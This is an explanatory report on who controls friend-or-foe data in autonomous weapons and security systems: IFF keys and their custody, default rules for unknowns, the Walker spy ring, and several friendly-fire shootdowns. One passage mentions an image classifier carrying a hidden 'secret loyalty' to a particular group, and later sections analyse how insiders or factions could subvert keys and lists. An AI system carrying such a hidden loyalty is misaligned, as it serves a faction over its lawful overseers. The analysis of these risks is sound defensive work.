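# Who controls the friend-or-foe lists inside autonomous weapons and security systems

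## What counts as a friend-or-foe list

A friend-or-foe list is any stored information that a system uses to sort people, vehicles or places into those to protect or admit and those to stop or attack. Missile batteries, armed drones and automatic gates all need one. The term covers more than lists of names, including secret numbers inside radios, libraries of radar signals and the contents of image-recognition models. Anyone who can alter this information can change whom a gun fires on or whom a gate lets in, without physical access to either.

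Machines have made such judgments for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, entered service in 1980 and needs no operator input between detecting a threat and firing on it, according to Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reports that armed forces have generally used such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians, but that these limits are loosening. In a later working paper, the ICRC (2026) warned that autonomous weapons built for use against people could come to be used in policing and other security work.

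### One guard system and four forms of list

In a hypothetical example, a single automated system guards an army depot. It opens and shuts the vehicle gate, watches the fence through cameras and a small radar, and controls a gun that can shoot down drones. For each of these tasks, it has to tell the depot's own people and machines from everyone else's, and its designers have given it four ways to do this.

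The depot's patrol drones carry a cryptographic key, which is a secret number. When the radar picks up a drone, a radio sends out a challenge, and only a drone with the right key can compute the right reply. This exchange, by which a platform proves that it belongs to the friendly side, is called identification friend or foe (IFF). It treats any platform that holds the key as a friend, without using a list of names. Adding a friend therefore means handing over a key, and removing one from a group that shares a key means giving everybody else a new one. The controlling authority is the office that decides which keys a network uses, who receives them and when they change.

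The gate uses an allowlist, a list of people who have permission to enter, and refuses anyone who isn't on it or treats them as unknown. The gun also has an explicit list, of places its software will not let it fire toward, which includes the clinic across the road. Armed forces keep a far larger version, the no-strike list, which names places such as hospitals and schools that they may not attack. Explicit lists are the easiest kind to read and edit because each line stands for one person or one building.

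The radar can't store a description of every stranger's drone, so it compares what it receives with a library of types (this size, this speed, this radio signal). It also applies rules, for instance that anything crossing the fence at night below fifty meters counts as a threat. A combat aircraft carries such a library in its mission data file, which lets it recognize threats and emitters (radars and other sources of radio signals). In the debate over autonomous weapons, the usual term for such a stored description is "target profile". *Target profiles* (2020), a paper from the British disarmament group Article 36, proposed using the concept to help define autonomous weapons.

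Changing one number in a rule can move a whole category of things from friend to foe, or the reverse, even though no entry names any of them. The Pentagon changed such a rule by memorandum in December 2025. The Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* describes new guidance on drones near military sites that updated the criteria for a "threat", which now include unauthorized surveillance. The department also chose not to give commanders very detailed criteria for when to engage, so part of this list is unwritten and depends on the judgment of the officer on the spot.

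Last, the depot's cameras feed a trained classifier, an image model that has learned from many photographs to tell a guard from an intruder. In a sense the classifier contains a list, but the list is spread across a great many numerical weights, so nobody can open the file and read who is on it. That makes a classifier a natural place to hide a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve a particular person or group.

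### Identity, proof and permission

A driver named Maria pulls up at the depot gate and holds out badge 4471 to show who she claims to be. This step is called identification. She then puts her finger on a reader, and the print matches the one on file for 4471. This is authentication, which means proving that someone or something is what it claims to be. Finally, the system looks up what 4471 may do. Maria may enter the main yard on weekdays but not the magazine where the explosives are. The permission attached to an identity is called authorization.

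The security industry makes the same distinctions. In Iteris' *Glossary of Security Categories*, a system must identify users or devices and then verify those identities before granting access. The glossary entry *authorization*, from the US standards agency NIST, collects definitions from many federal documents, some of which cover both a user's privileges and the act of granting them. Maria has permission to enter the yard, but someone else has permission to decide what she may do. An attacker would gain more by stealing the second permission.

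Suppose a clerk with access to the database deletes Maria's entry or quietly adds the magazine to it. The fingerprint reader still identifies her correctly, but the system applies the wrong permissions. Better authentication of drivers can't prevent this, though better authentication of clerks might.

In air defense, "identification" has a broader meaning, because an enemy aircraft does not present credentials. *FM 3-01.44* (2022), the U.S. Army's manual on short-range air defense, bases positive identification on observing and analyzing a target's characteristics by eye, electronic sensors, IFF or other means. The defender assigns an identity to the target and may get it wrong.

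### Weapons that act and software that advises

The consequences of a wrong identification depend on what the system can do next. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive's 2023 version also includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has picked. There is no agreed international definition, the Congressional Research Service notes, and the American categories depend mainly on the operator's role rather than technical sophistication, so a weapon can qualify without containing any AI.

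The word "select" overstates what autonomous weapons do. The working assumption in the field, Sari writes, is that they match sensor data against a profile their operators set beforehand, rather than defining their own sets of targets. The ICRC (2022) likewise describes a weapon that triggers its own strike based on sensor information and a generalized target profile. If that is right, whoever writes the profile has already done a good part of the selecting before anyone launches the weapon.

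Advisory software, which the literature calls a decision support system, does not use force itself. Project Maven, a US military program, detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images and passes the results to human analysts. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) write in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that a false identification in an autonomous weapon can lead at once to lethal action, while in advisory software it does harm only if a human acts on it. They add that people tend to over-rely on such software and can end up passively approving its recommendations. A false entry in an advisory system must therefore also get past a human, though that check may be weak.

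The boundary can also move without any change to the hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites the Altius, a drone made by the defense company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on whether to strike. It counts as a semi-autonomous weapon because of design choices and operating procedure. A 2026 White House memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

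### What happens to the unlisted

Much of what a sensor detects is on no list. A correct IFF reply is evidence of a friend, but a friend with a broken radio can't reply, so a missing reply doesn't prove that something is hostile. Every system therefore needs a default rule for anything that no list or reply identifies. The two obvious defaults for the depot's gun are to hold fire on unknowns or to treat them as hostile.

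The table below shows the effect of four edits under each rule, assuming that nothing is on both lists, that anything added was previously on neither, and that the gun fires on everything it classifies as hostile.

| Edit | Unknown means hold fire | Unknown means hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Add a friend | No change; the gun would have held fire anyway | A target becomes safe |
| Remove a friend | No change; it becomes an unknown, and the gun holds fire | A protected person or machine becomes a target |
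| Add a foe | Something previously safe becomes a target | No change; it was already a target |
| Remove a foe | An enemy becomes safe | No change; it remains a target |

Deleting one of the depot's own drones from the friend list is harmless if the rule for unlisted objects is "hold fire", but gets the drone destroyed if the rule is "hostile". Under "hold fire", the gun targets only listed foes, so the friend list has no effect on firing. Under "hostile", it targets everything that isn't a listed friend, so the foe list has no effect. A security officer who guards the foe list closely and lets anyone edit the friend list has therefore made a sensible choice under "hold fire" but a terrible one under "hostile".

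The default rule is therefore part of the friend-or-foe list, and its most powerful entry, because changing it changes how the system treats everything unlisted at once. This also means that an edit to the list can have a delayed effect. If an edit removes a friend while the default is "hold fire", the gun still won't fire on that friend, and a reviewer who checks only whether the edit changed the gun's behavior will find nothing wrong. The friend can come to harm later, when someone else changes the default, possibly for good reasons.

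Both rules exist in official doctrine. Under "weapons tight", which the U.S. Army calls the normal status, air defense units may fire only on targets identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire on anything not positively identified as friendly. A third status, "weapons hold", forbids fire except in self-defense or on orders from a higher authority. The area air defense commander, or a subordinate with delegated authority, declares the status for a particular area and time. The U.S. Army's 2023 manual on countering drones also allows separate statuses for airplanes, helicopters and drones, so a drone missing from the friend list might be shot down at a time when a helicopter missing from it would not be.

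The match with the table is not exact. "Weapons free" gives a crew permission to fire, but the crew can look again and decline. Real systems also use more than two labels. An old U.S. Army manual for the Patriot missile battery has friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown and hostile, and each needs its own rule. Gates are simpler. Nearly all of them keep out anyone not on the list, so deleting Maria locks her out and adding a stranger lets the stranger in.

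### Five powers that "control" can mean

Control of a list involves several powers that usually belong to different people. At the depot, an intelligence analyst supplies information by reporting that smugglers fly a certain type of drone. A clerk edits the library to add that type. An officer approves the change, which under dual authorization takes effect only after at least two authorized people approve it. A technician distributes the new version to the radar and the gun. A guard at a console may be able to override the gun when it is about to fire.

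According to Sari, NATO's procedure for planned strikes spreads these powers across a large organization. Staff develop candidate targets, reviewers validate them, headquarters sends the approved list to the component commands, and the people who will fire must confirm that what they see is the target on the list. The U.S. Army's planning guidance for brigades facing drones also separates the authority to identify from the authority to engage.

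Misuse of any of the five powers can undermine the others. An analyst without access to the database can still corrupt the list by supplying a false report, which an honest clerk will enter and an honest officer will sign. According to the U.S. Army, an air defense unit that has lost all contact with headquarters decides for itself under the latest published rules. Someone who controls distribution can therefore keep an old list in force by delaying an update. An override helps only if the guard has time to use it and an independent reason to doubt the screen. To find out afterward which power someone used, investigators need a record that the person could not alter or erase. The strongest kind is an append-only log, which lets people add entries but not change or remove them without detection.

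### Error, insider and faction

On 26 February 2026, the US military used a laser to shoot down a US Customs and Border Protection drone near the Mexican border because it took the drone for a threat (Funk and Toropin, 2026). Congressional aides told Reuters that Mexican drug cartels often fly drones in that area (Reuters, in StratNews Global's *U.S. Military Downs Customs Drone Near Mexico Border*, 2026). By these accounts, the misidentification was unintentional.

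An insider, someone who misuses legitimate access, could have caused the same wreckage. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive, as summarized by the Federation of American Scientists, listed causes of failure ranging from human error and faulty code to enemy cyber attack. An insider's edit does not fit neatly in that range because it is neither an accident nor an enemy break-in. It comes from a valid account, in the proper format, and often during working hours. The depot still has some protection because the insider's colleagues want the list to be right, so a second signature or a routine comparison has a fair chance of catching the change.

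A faction is a group within a state or organization that acts together outside the lawful chain of command, as in a coup or a mutiny. Its members may include the colleague who gives the second signature and the officer who reads the log. If they already hold the right posts, they may not need to falsify anything, because they can issue a new default rule or a new set of keys through normal channels. Checks that work against one dishonest clerk can then fail completely, unless some of the people who run them are outside the faction's control.

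## Cryptographic identification and the people who hold its keys

The radio exchange that protects the depot's patrol drones is a small version of a system that armed forces have used since the Second World War. A device called an interrogator, which usually works alongside a radar, sends a query, and a radio aboard the aircraft, called a transponder, sends a reply. In encrypted versions, each device has a small cryptographic computer that holds the key.

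### From challenge to label

When a battery's radar picks up an aircraft, the interrogator sends a coded challenge in the direction of the radar beam. The aircraft's transponder ignores invalid challenges, because otherwise an enemy could make friendly aircraft reveal themselves by sending challenges of its own. If the challenge is valid, the aircraft's computer combines it with the key to compute a reply, which the transponder broadcasts in all directions. The battery's computer uses the same key to check the reply. If the reply is correct, the radar operator sees the blip marked as a friend.

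If the reply is wrong or missing, the result is "no valid reply" and the aircraft remains an unknown. The interrogator on the Stinger, an American shoulder-fired missile, reports its results as sounds. Two beeps mean a positive friend, one beep means a possible friend that answered only in an unencrypted mode, and many beeps mean an unknown. Silence means that the equipment has failed. There is no sound for "enemy", because a neutral airliner would also fail the test. Question-and-answer systems can only identify friends, according to *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (1993), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

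The study adds that when one side dominates the air, an unidentified aircraft is probably friendly. In an invented example, 190 friendly aircraft and 10 hostile ones are flying, and one friendly transponder in ten is broken or switched off. The battery gets no valid reply from 19 friendly aircraft and 10 hostile ones, so about two-thirds of the aircraft it can't identify are on its own side. How the crew should treat them depends on the default rule. Armed forces set that rule in their rules of engagement, as a companion chapter, *Avoiding Fratricide* (1993), explains. Official inquiries into friendly-fire shootdowns have had to examine those rules as well as the radios.

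### Why guessing fails

A toy version of the exchange has sixteen possible replies, numbered 0 to 15. Today's key is 12, and the rule is to add the key to the challenge and subtract 16 if the total is 16 or more. The battery sends 9. A friendly aircraft adds 12 to get 21, subtracts 16 and answers 5. The battery has done the same calculation, so it accepts the answer. An intruder without the key has one chance in sixteen of guessing 5. Replaying a recorded answer later doesn't help, because the next challenge is 2 and the right reply is 14.

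A one in sixteen chance of guessing the reply is still far too high, so the battery sends another challenge. Each new challenge divides the intruder's chances by sixteen. The chance of guessing eight replies in a row is one in 16^8 = 2^32, or about one in 4.3 billion. A single exchange with a 32-bit reply would give the same protection.

The sixteen replies come from Mode 4, the encrypted format that American forces used for decades, in which the reply could start after any of sixteen delays. *Protocols* (2020), a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, gives about 250 challenges a second as the usual rate for this family of equipment. At that rate, eight challenges would take about a thirtieth of a second.

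The toy cipher is insecure because anyone who overhears 9 and 5 can subtract one from the other and recover the key. Designers of real ciphers try to make it impossible to work out the key from overheard messages, even for someone who has recorded many exchanges. If they succeed, an attacker's best hope is to get the key from a person or machine that already has it.

### From wartime radios to Mode 5

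IFF was needed because radar could detect an aircraft at night or through cloud but showed friend and enemy as the same kind of blip. In 1937 the British ran an antenna wire along the fuselage of a few test aircraft and switched it on and off, which made the radar echo pulse in a recognizable pattern. By late 1940 the Royal Air Force was fitting large numbers of aircraft with transponders that picked up a radar pulse and sent back a stronger one. A later set, the Mark III, used its own frequency and became standard for the American, British and Canadian air forces.

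These early transponders replied to any correct interrogation signal, and sending one required no secret. According to Anderson, decrypted messages revealed in January 1944 that the Germans were tracking Allied bombers at twice the normal radar range by triggering their IFF. Some experts wanted to abandon the system.

In 1954 the US began work on an encrypted mode, which became Mode 4. Its challenge carried up to 32 pulses of encrypted data, so the transponder and interrogator could verify each other's signals. Pilots still didn't entirely trust it. Several told the Office of Technology Assessment that they had switched off their transponders when they entered enemy airspace over Vietnam because they feared a query would give them away.

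They had some reason to worry. The office wrote that an enemy could record valid queries and rebroadcast them, or try to guess one. It put the number of possible queries in the thousands, far fewer than the 2^32 patterns that 32 on-or-off pulses would allow, and said equipment could send scores of guesses a second. At sixty a second, six thousand guesses take less than two minutes. Changing the codes often would have helped, but that meant delivering printed keys and setting them by hand in each transponder.

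Mode 4's replacement, Mode 5, changes its code every few seconds instead of once a day, Aviation Today (2019) reported. It also spreads its signal differently, and its replies can carry more data. Collins Aerospace, which makes the equipment, lists national origin codes and platform identification numbers among the additions. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a report from the Pentagon's operational testing office, describes a "lethal interrogation", a final challenge that a weapons crew sends just before firing and that a transponder answers even on standby. The new system was slow to mature. In the mid-2000s the National Security Agency (NSA), which certifies American military ciphers, delayed approval of the cryptographic computers over a concern that an enemy could imitate the basic Mode 5 reply. In a 2013 exercise off the US East Coast, testers found that the Patriot battery and Aegis,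 the Navy's shipboard air defense system, both needed improvement in their use of the lethal interrogation.

Changing codes every few seconds defeats an enemy who records and replays them but does much less against an insider. Engineers had planned a similar feature for the Mark XV, an earlier system that the Pentagon canceled in 1990. Each computer would receive one "seed" key and generate every later code from it, in step with all the others, until somebody supplied a new seed. If Mode 5 generates its codes similarly, anyone who steals the seed and a working computer gets the whole sequence of codes, however fast they change.

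### A key's journey to the cockpit

The communications security (COMSEC) documents that govern these keys divide the work among several offices, each with a different opportunity to misuse a key.

The NSA generates keys at its own facilities. According to a U.S. Air Force instruction, it is also the controlling authority for some of them and must act, or recommend action, when someone compromises a key. A dishonest NSA employee could copy a key before any squadron received it, and the agency itself could decline to make one.

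The controlling authority for Mode 4 was the Joint COMSEC Management Office at MacDill Air Force Base in Florida, according to *Information on Identification, Friend or Foe (IFF) Systems* (2011), a memorandum from the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, the Pentagon agency that handles arms sales. A controlling authority can leave a unit off the key's distribution list, add one that should not be there, or bring forward the date of a key change. Every unit in a cryptonet, the group that shares a key, has to follow the controlling authority's directions about that key, including units from other services and units senior to it.

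Foreign buyers go to the same office in Florida. Under the 2011 memorandum, a buyer's national distribution authority or its local custodians requested Mode 4 keys there. The US was then starting to sell equipment that could run both Mode 4 and Mode 5, but at first buyers could use only Mode 4 because the NSA would issue only a test key for Mode 5. Buyers therefore depended on the US to use the better mode of equipment they already owned. Turkey has tried to reduce this kind of dependence by building its own IFF equipment.

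Keys pass from the controlling authority to COMSEC accounts, each with a custodian who stores the material and accounts for it. The Air Force keeps a central office of record for all its accounts. *EKMS-1E* (2017), the US Navy's manual, has chapters on safeguarding, audits and incident reporting, and an earlier edition, *EKMS-1B*, warns of prosecution under the espionage laws. The Air Force also barred a COMSEC account from acting as controlling authority for keys, so that the custodian who stores the keys does not also decide who belongs in the network. A custodian can still copy a key, or send it late or to the wrong place.

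Finally, a technician loads the key into the aircraft. BAE Systems' *Identification Friend or Foe (IFF)* describes a cryptographic computer that takes a new operational key each day. If the technician skips this step or loads yesterday's key, the aircraft can't identify itself as friendly. Honest mistakes can also prevent identification. DOT&E reports that at the start of the 2013 exercise, the Aegis system could not come online because the published procedures for starting its Mode 5 interrogator were wrong.

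Link 16, the encrypted radio network on which aircraft, ships and missile batteries share what they have detected, also needs keys. A unit that lost its Link 16 key but kept its IFF key would still answer challenges as a friend, but it would stop receiving other units' identifications. Even with the right keys, some command systems in the 2013 exercise could not pass Mode 5 identifications directly over Link 16, because the services had not all adopted the same version of the message standard.

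Colleagues notice a withheld key more easily than a leaked one, because an aircraft without the current key fails its next identification check and somebody will ask why. If someone sells a copy of the key, everyone's equipment keeps working as before, and the buyer can use the key too.

### The end of Mode 4

The NSA, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and NATO required Mode 5 to replace Mode 4 by 30 June 2020. Collins Aerospace says that as of June 2020 the Pentagon's AIMS program office, which oversees IFF standards, stopped generating Mode 4 keys and told all users to convert. The 2011 memorandum gives the AIMS office only the job of certifying equipment and names the Florida office as controlling authority, so it isn't clear from outside who decided to stop the keys. Several offices may well have had to agree.

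Manufacturers had built over 40,000 sets of the Mark XII, the system that used Mode 4, and about 25,000 were still in use in the early 1990s. Sets that had not been upgraded by 2020 still switched on and could reply to civil air traffic control, which needs no key. But once the last Mode 4 keys ran out, an air force could not get another from the United States. Without a key, its aircraft could no longer prove by encrypted reply that they were friendly, even though nobody had physically altered their equipment.

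This retirement was orderly, and owners had years of warning. A government that wanted to disarm a client, or a faction that had taken over the issuing office, could produce the same failure with much less notice, and the equipment has no means of detecting the reason. Another changeover is already under way. General Dynamics' *Identification Friend Or Foe (IFF) Crypto Systems* advertises units that can run several IFF algorithms while forces move from today's Mode 5 security to a newer standard.

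### The Walker ring

John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer and communications specialist, sold American cipher keys to the Soviet Union. His spying lasted from 1967 to 1985. Walker left the Navy in 1976 but continued to get material through others, chiefly Jerry Whitworth, a Navy communications specialist with access to current keys. Walker's son Michael, a sailor, supplied documents.

The keys included those for the KW-37, a machine that protected the Navy's broadcast orders to ships at sea. In January 1968 North Korea captured the USS Pueblo, an intelligence ship, with cipher equipment of this kind aboard. The Navy issued new keys, the standard remedy for a lost machine. This normally works because the machine is of little use without them, but it could not work while someone was selling the new keys too.

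The custody rules of the time dealt mainly with theft, loss and outsiders. They required clearances, locked storage and regular inventories, but Walker and Whitworth had clearances and opened the safes as part of their jobs. They copied the key lists and put the originals back, so an inventory would find nothing missing. Cipher machines also cannot detect that someone else has a copy of the key. A long-standing family quarrel ended the ring. Walker's former wife, Barbara, went to the FBI in 1984, and agents arrested Walker in May 1985 after he left documents at a drop site in the Maryland countryside.

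Walker pleaded guilty and testified against Whitworth in a deal that reduced Michael's sentence. Walker received life in prison, and Whitworth got 365 years and a $410,000 fine.

Public accounts of the case do not establish that the ring sold IFF keys. The best-documented sales concern machines that encrypted messages. The case is still strong evidence about key custody in general, because the system failed for about seventeen years to detect spies who had authorized access. Mode 4 keys were also distributed on paper and handled by the same sort of custodian, and no obvious rule would have protected them better. Electronic keys reduce the amount of paper that a custodian can photograph, but people still have to administer the computers that hold them.

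### Membership is not obedience

Anderson points out that if an interrogator sends a challenge and gets a correct reply within 20 milliseconds, the operator knows only that someone with the key is within about 2,000 miles, given the speed of light. The reply may not come from the aircraft on the screen. Anderson retells a story in which Cuban jets got through South African air defenses in the 1980s by relaying the challenges to a South African bomber and sending back its answers. A former South African officer disputes it, saying that the country's IFF didn't yet use cryptography, and the story may be folklore. Such a relay is possible in principle even if the story is false, but newer systems make it difficult by checking the direction and travel time of the signals.

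An operator who treats anyone with the key as a friend is assuming that every copy of the key is in equipment under trustworthy control. That assumption fails if a spy copies the key or a unit mutinies. When a squadron stops obeying the government, its transponders still contain the key, so every loyal battery that challenges it will identify it as friendly. The Wagner fighters who marched toward Moscow in June 2023 had been on Russia's side in Ukraine until shortly before, and no cipher could have detected their change of mind.

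Armed forces authenticate orders through a different process from the one that identifies aircraft. The United States uses the Sealed Authentication System to verify nuclear orders, and *EKMS-1B* refers holders of that material to separate rules for items under two-person control. These codes can show that an order came from someone who held the right code, but not that the recipient will carry it out. An IFF reply contains no information about orders.

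Cutting off a disloyal unit that shares a key with others is also much harder than cancelling one badge. Anderson describes a parking garage in which each subscriber's token has its own key, derived from the token's number and a master key that the garage keeps, so the garage can cut off one subscriber without affecting the rest. An air force could in principle give each aircraft its own key, but then every interrogator would need either the master key or a full set of individual keys, and the loss of one interrogator could expose every aircraft's key. The identification numbers in Mode 5 may help single out an aircraft, but only if its crew can't set the transponder to another aircraft's number.

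After a mutiny, giving the loyal forces a new key takes time. In a hypothetical air force of 200 aircraft, 12 mutiny. The controlling authority issues a new key at once, and it reaches 158 of the loyal aircraft but not the other 30, which are at remote airfields. Only some missile batteries have it.

| Aircraft | Battery with the new key | Battery with the old key |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal, with the new key (158) | Friend | No valid reply |
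| Loyal, with the old key (30) | No valid reply | Friend |
| Mutinous, with the old key (12) | No valid reply | Friend |

A battery that missed the key change accepts the 12 mutinous aircraft and fails to recognize 158 loyal ones. A battery that received the new key can't distinguish the 12 mutinous aircraft from the 30 stranded ones. Under "weapons free" it may fire on all 42, while under "weapons tight" it needs other evidence that an aircraft is hostile before it may fire. Letting batteries accept both keys for a few days would protect the 30 stranded aircraft, but it would also protect the 12 mutinous ones.

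Stored codes can prolong the confusion. Crews could program an older version of the Stinger's interrogator with enough Mode 4 codes for four days, so a team could keep using it after losing contact with headquarters or rejecting its orders. The controlling authority can cancel those codes early, but only by getting new ones to every loyal unit that loaded the same ones. The cancellation fails if even one custodian who sympathizes with the mutineers gives them the new codes.

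All of this assumes that the controlling authority is loyal. If its staff side with the 12, they can use the proper channels to send the new key to the mutineers and to the batteries around the capital, and leave the other 188 aircraft with the old one. Those batteries would then identify the 12 as friends and the 188 as unknown.

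## How a friend label affects the decision to fire or admit

A loyal battery that gets a correct reply from a mutinous aircraft marks it as a friend. The label's effect depends on how the battery's designers connected it to the weapon. A label can inform a person's decision, block an action or trigger one.

The depot's designers could have given the gun's friend label any of these roles. If the console shows a green symbol beside a friendly drone and the guard decides whether to fire, the label is advice. If the software stops the gun from firing at a drone with a green symbol, even when the guard presses the button, the label is a block. If the gun fires by itself at any drone without the symbol, a missing label is a trigger.

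Suppose a fault leaves the depot's own drones without their friend label on 20 flights a year. If the gun fires at any drone without a label, it shoots at all 20. If the label is only advice to the guard, and the guard recognizes 19 of the 20 from the flight schedule, the gun shoots at one. The guard's approval adds safety only when the guard has information from a source other than the labels' database. If the schedule comes from that database too, one fault can corrupt both, and the guard may approve all 20 shots.

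A block on firing at labeled friends protects them even from a frightened guard. It also gives a good deal of power to whoever edits the friend list, because the gun can't fire at an intruder's drone that is falsely labeled a friend, even if the guard can see a bomb underneath it. The designers can add an override, but the guard could then also use it to fire at a real friend.

### Stored rules in Aegis and Patriot

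Real air defense systems combine these couplings, and their crews can switch between them during a fight. On ships with Aegis, a doctrine review board of officers and senior enlisted sailors meets before each deployment. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes how the board studies the coming mission and prepares "packages" of settings for semi-automatic and fully automatic behavior, which the captain can later activate. A bad setting could therefore have no effect for months, until the captain activates its package, probably in an emergency.

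A Patriot battery's computer contains classification criteria that determine which symbol a radar track gets on the screen, and the rules of engagement govern what the crew does about that symbol. The crew orders each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the computer launches at whatever meets the criteria unless the crew stops it. The crew selects the mode at the console, normally under orders from battalion headquarters.

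Reports on Patriot call a battery "autonomous" when it works without its usual connection to headquarters, even if its crew orders every launch by hand.

Even then, the crew may not exercise much judgment. Feldman and colleagues list trust in the system among the causes of Patriot's friendly-fire losses in Iraq. They advise designers to assume that people who hand over any part of a task to a machine have handed over all of it. On that view, a label that is officially advice can in practice determine whether the crew fires.

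### A Tornado with no reply

On the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending toward an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the symbol on the crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight toward them. The crew sent an IFF challenge, got no response and fired. The Patriot missile killed both airmen in the Tornado.

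The Patriot crew had no friend label for the Tornado because the aircraft's IFF had failed, and the computer had wrongly labelled it a foe. The Tornado was then about a minute's flying time from the battery. FlightGlobal reported that the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry suspected a power failure in the IFF equipment, which had seemed to the airmen to be working normally. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the power failure also disabled the cockpit light that should have warned them.

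The Patriot crew might have recognized the jet anyway with a wider view of the airspace. Part of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighboring battery. According to a copy of the board's findings in *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, a thread on a pilots' forum, the board judged that the crew would have been more likely to identify the Tornado as a friend with a broken IFF if they had had better information.

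The inquiry did not find that the crew had broken any rules. Caplin (2004), the defence minister who reported to Parliament, said that the immediate cause was misidentification by a battery following its self-defense rules, and that no single cause was to blame. The same statement, as given in the House of Lords (Hansard, 2004), mentions the "wide" criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists eight contributory factors, including Patriot's criteria, rules of engagement, crew training and IFF procedures. A news report copied into *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)* quotes the finding that the rules were "not sufficiently robust" to protect a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

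The crew could formally choose whether to fire, but they were newly trained and had about a minute to decide. A symbol marked the target as hostile, and a rule allowed them to shoot. A supervisor who checked only whether they had followed procedure would have found nothing wrong.

One argument for wide criteria is that they catch more real missiles, including unexpected types, and a battery that misses one may be destroyed. In the same war, Patriot missiles also hit a US Navy jet, and a battery locked on to an American F-16. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defense secretary, reviewed the errors and still called Patriot's missile defense a "substantial success", SpaceNews reported. The same settings could have contributed to both the errors and the success.

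### Two helicopters and the wrong code

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. The helicopters were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish representatives. The F-15 pilots mistook the Black Hawks for Hinds, helicopters that Iraq flew.

The Black Hawk helicopters were sending the wrong code in *Mode I*, an older, unencrypted IFF format. They were using the code for outside the no-fly zone when they should have changed to the one for inside it, according to New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*. Their code in another format, Mode II, was correct. Controllers aboard an AWACS, a radar plane directing air traffic, did not tell the crews about the mistake.

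The wrong code was in use, but it did not explain why the F-15s got no electronic response. The president of the Air Force's accident board had concluded that it did. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), calls that conclusion erroneous. GAO, which investigates for Congress, interviewed over 160 people and reviewed the board's work.

Without a response, the helicopters counted as unknowns, and the rules required the pilots to identify them by eye before firing. Each pilot made a single pass, at a speed, height and distance from which they were unlikely to see the markings. The lead pilot decided that the helicopters were Hinds. The second pilot could not positively identify them but did not tell the lead pilot. The false foe label therefore came from the visual check, which was supposed to be independent of the electronics.

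The AWACS crew knew that Black Hawks were in the area. Controllers had tracked the helicopters on their screens that morning until the helicopters landed, then suspended their symbols. The F-15 pilots twice reported that they could not identify the helicopters electronically, but nobody on the AWACS told them whose they might be. The Airborne Command Element, an officer on the AWACS, had authority to stop the encounter. The pilots were supposed to report unknown aircraft to this officer but did not. A commander had repeated that requirement about a week earlier, after F-15 pilots at first ignored an order to break off an intercept.

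The accident board blamed a chain of failures, starting with unclear guidance from headquarters and ending with errors by the two pilots. One officer faced a court-martial and was acquitted. The Air Force and the Defense Department took hundreds of corrective actions, including having planners put Black Hawk flight times on the daily Air Tasking Order, the schedule of military flights. That schedule is also a simple friend-or-foe list, since those times would have given the pilots a reason to expect American helicopters even without a transponder reply.

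### The Gettysburg's unknown aircraft

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 jets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Two airmen ejected from the first jet before the missile hit it. The other missile missed the second jet by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the carrier's group with drones and cruise missiles, and the Gettysburg's crew thought the jets were more cruise missiles.

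The ship's screens showed the jets as "unknown". The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, Air Force Times reported. If they had, the unknown jets could not have been American, so this mistaken belief was a major reason the crew judged them hostile.

The ship's IFF had been failing on and off for weeks. According to the Navy investigation quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the displays sometimes showed stale IFF data or no Mode 5 data, and the system sometimes failed to match its IFF data with tracks from a network ships use to share radar data. Link 16, which could have shown where friendly aircraft were, had also dropped out repeatedly and was down for about three hours on the evening of the shootdown. A helicopter landing had forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage, and the radar on an early-warning plane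 overhead was having problems too.

Some of the crew knew about the IFF faults, since several sailors described them to the investigators. But nobody had reported the faults properly up the chain of command, and the sailors on watch when the ship fired did not know about them. Those sailors had come on duty while the jets were returning, according to The Washington Times (2025). The investigation described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. A missing friend label means much less when the equipment is broken.

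The investigators still blamed the captain, calling the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that they also found sailors across the carrier's group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. The group's legal officer noticed friendly tracks where the supposed missile was, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

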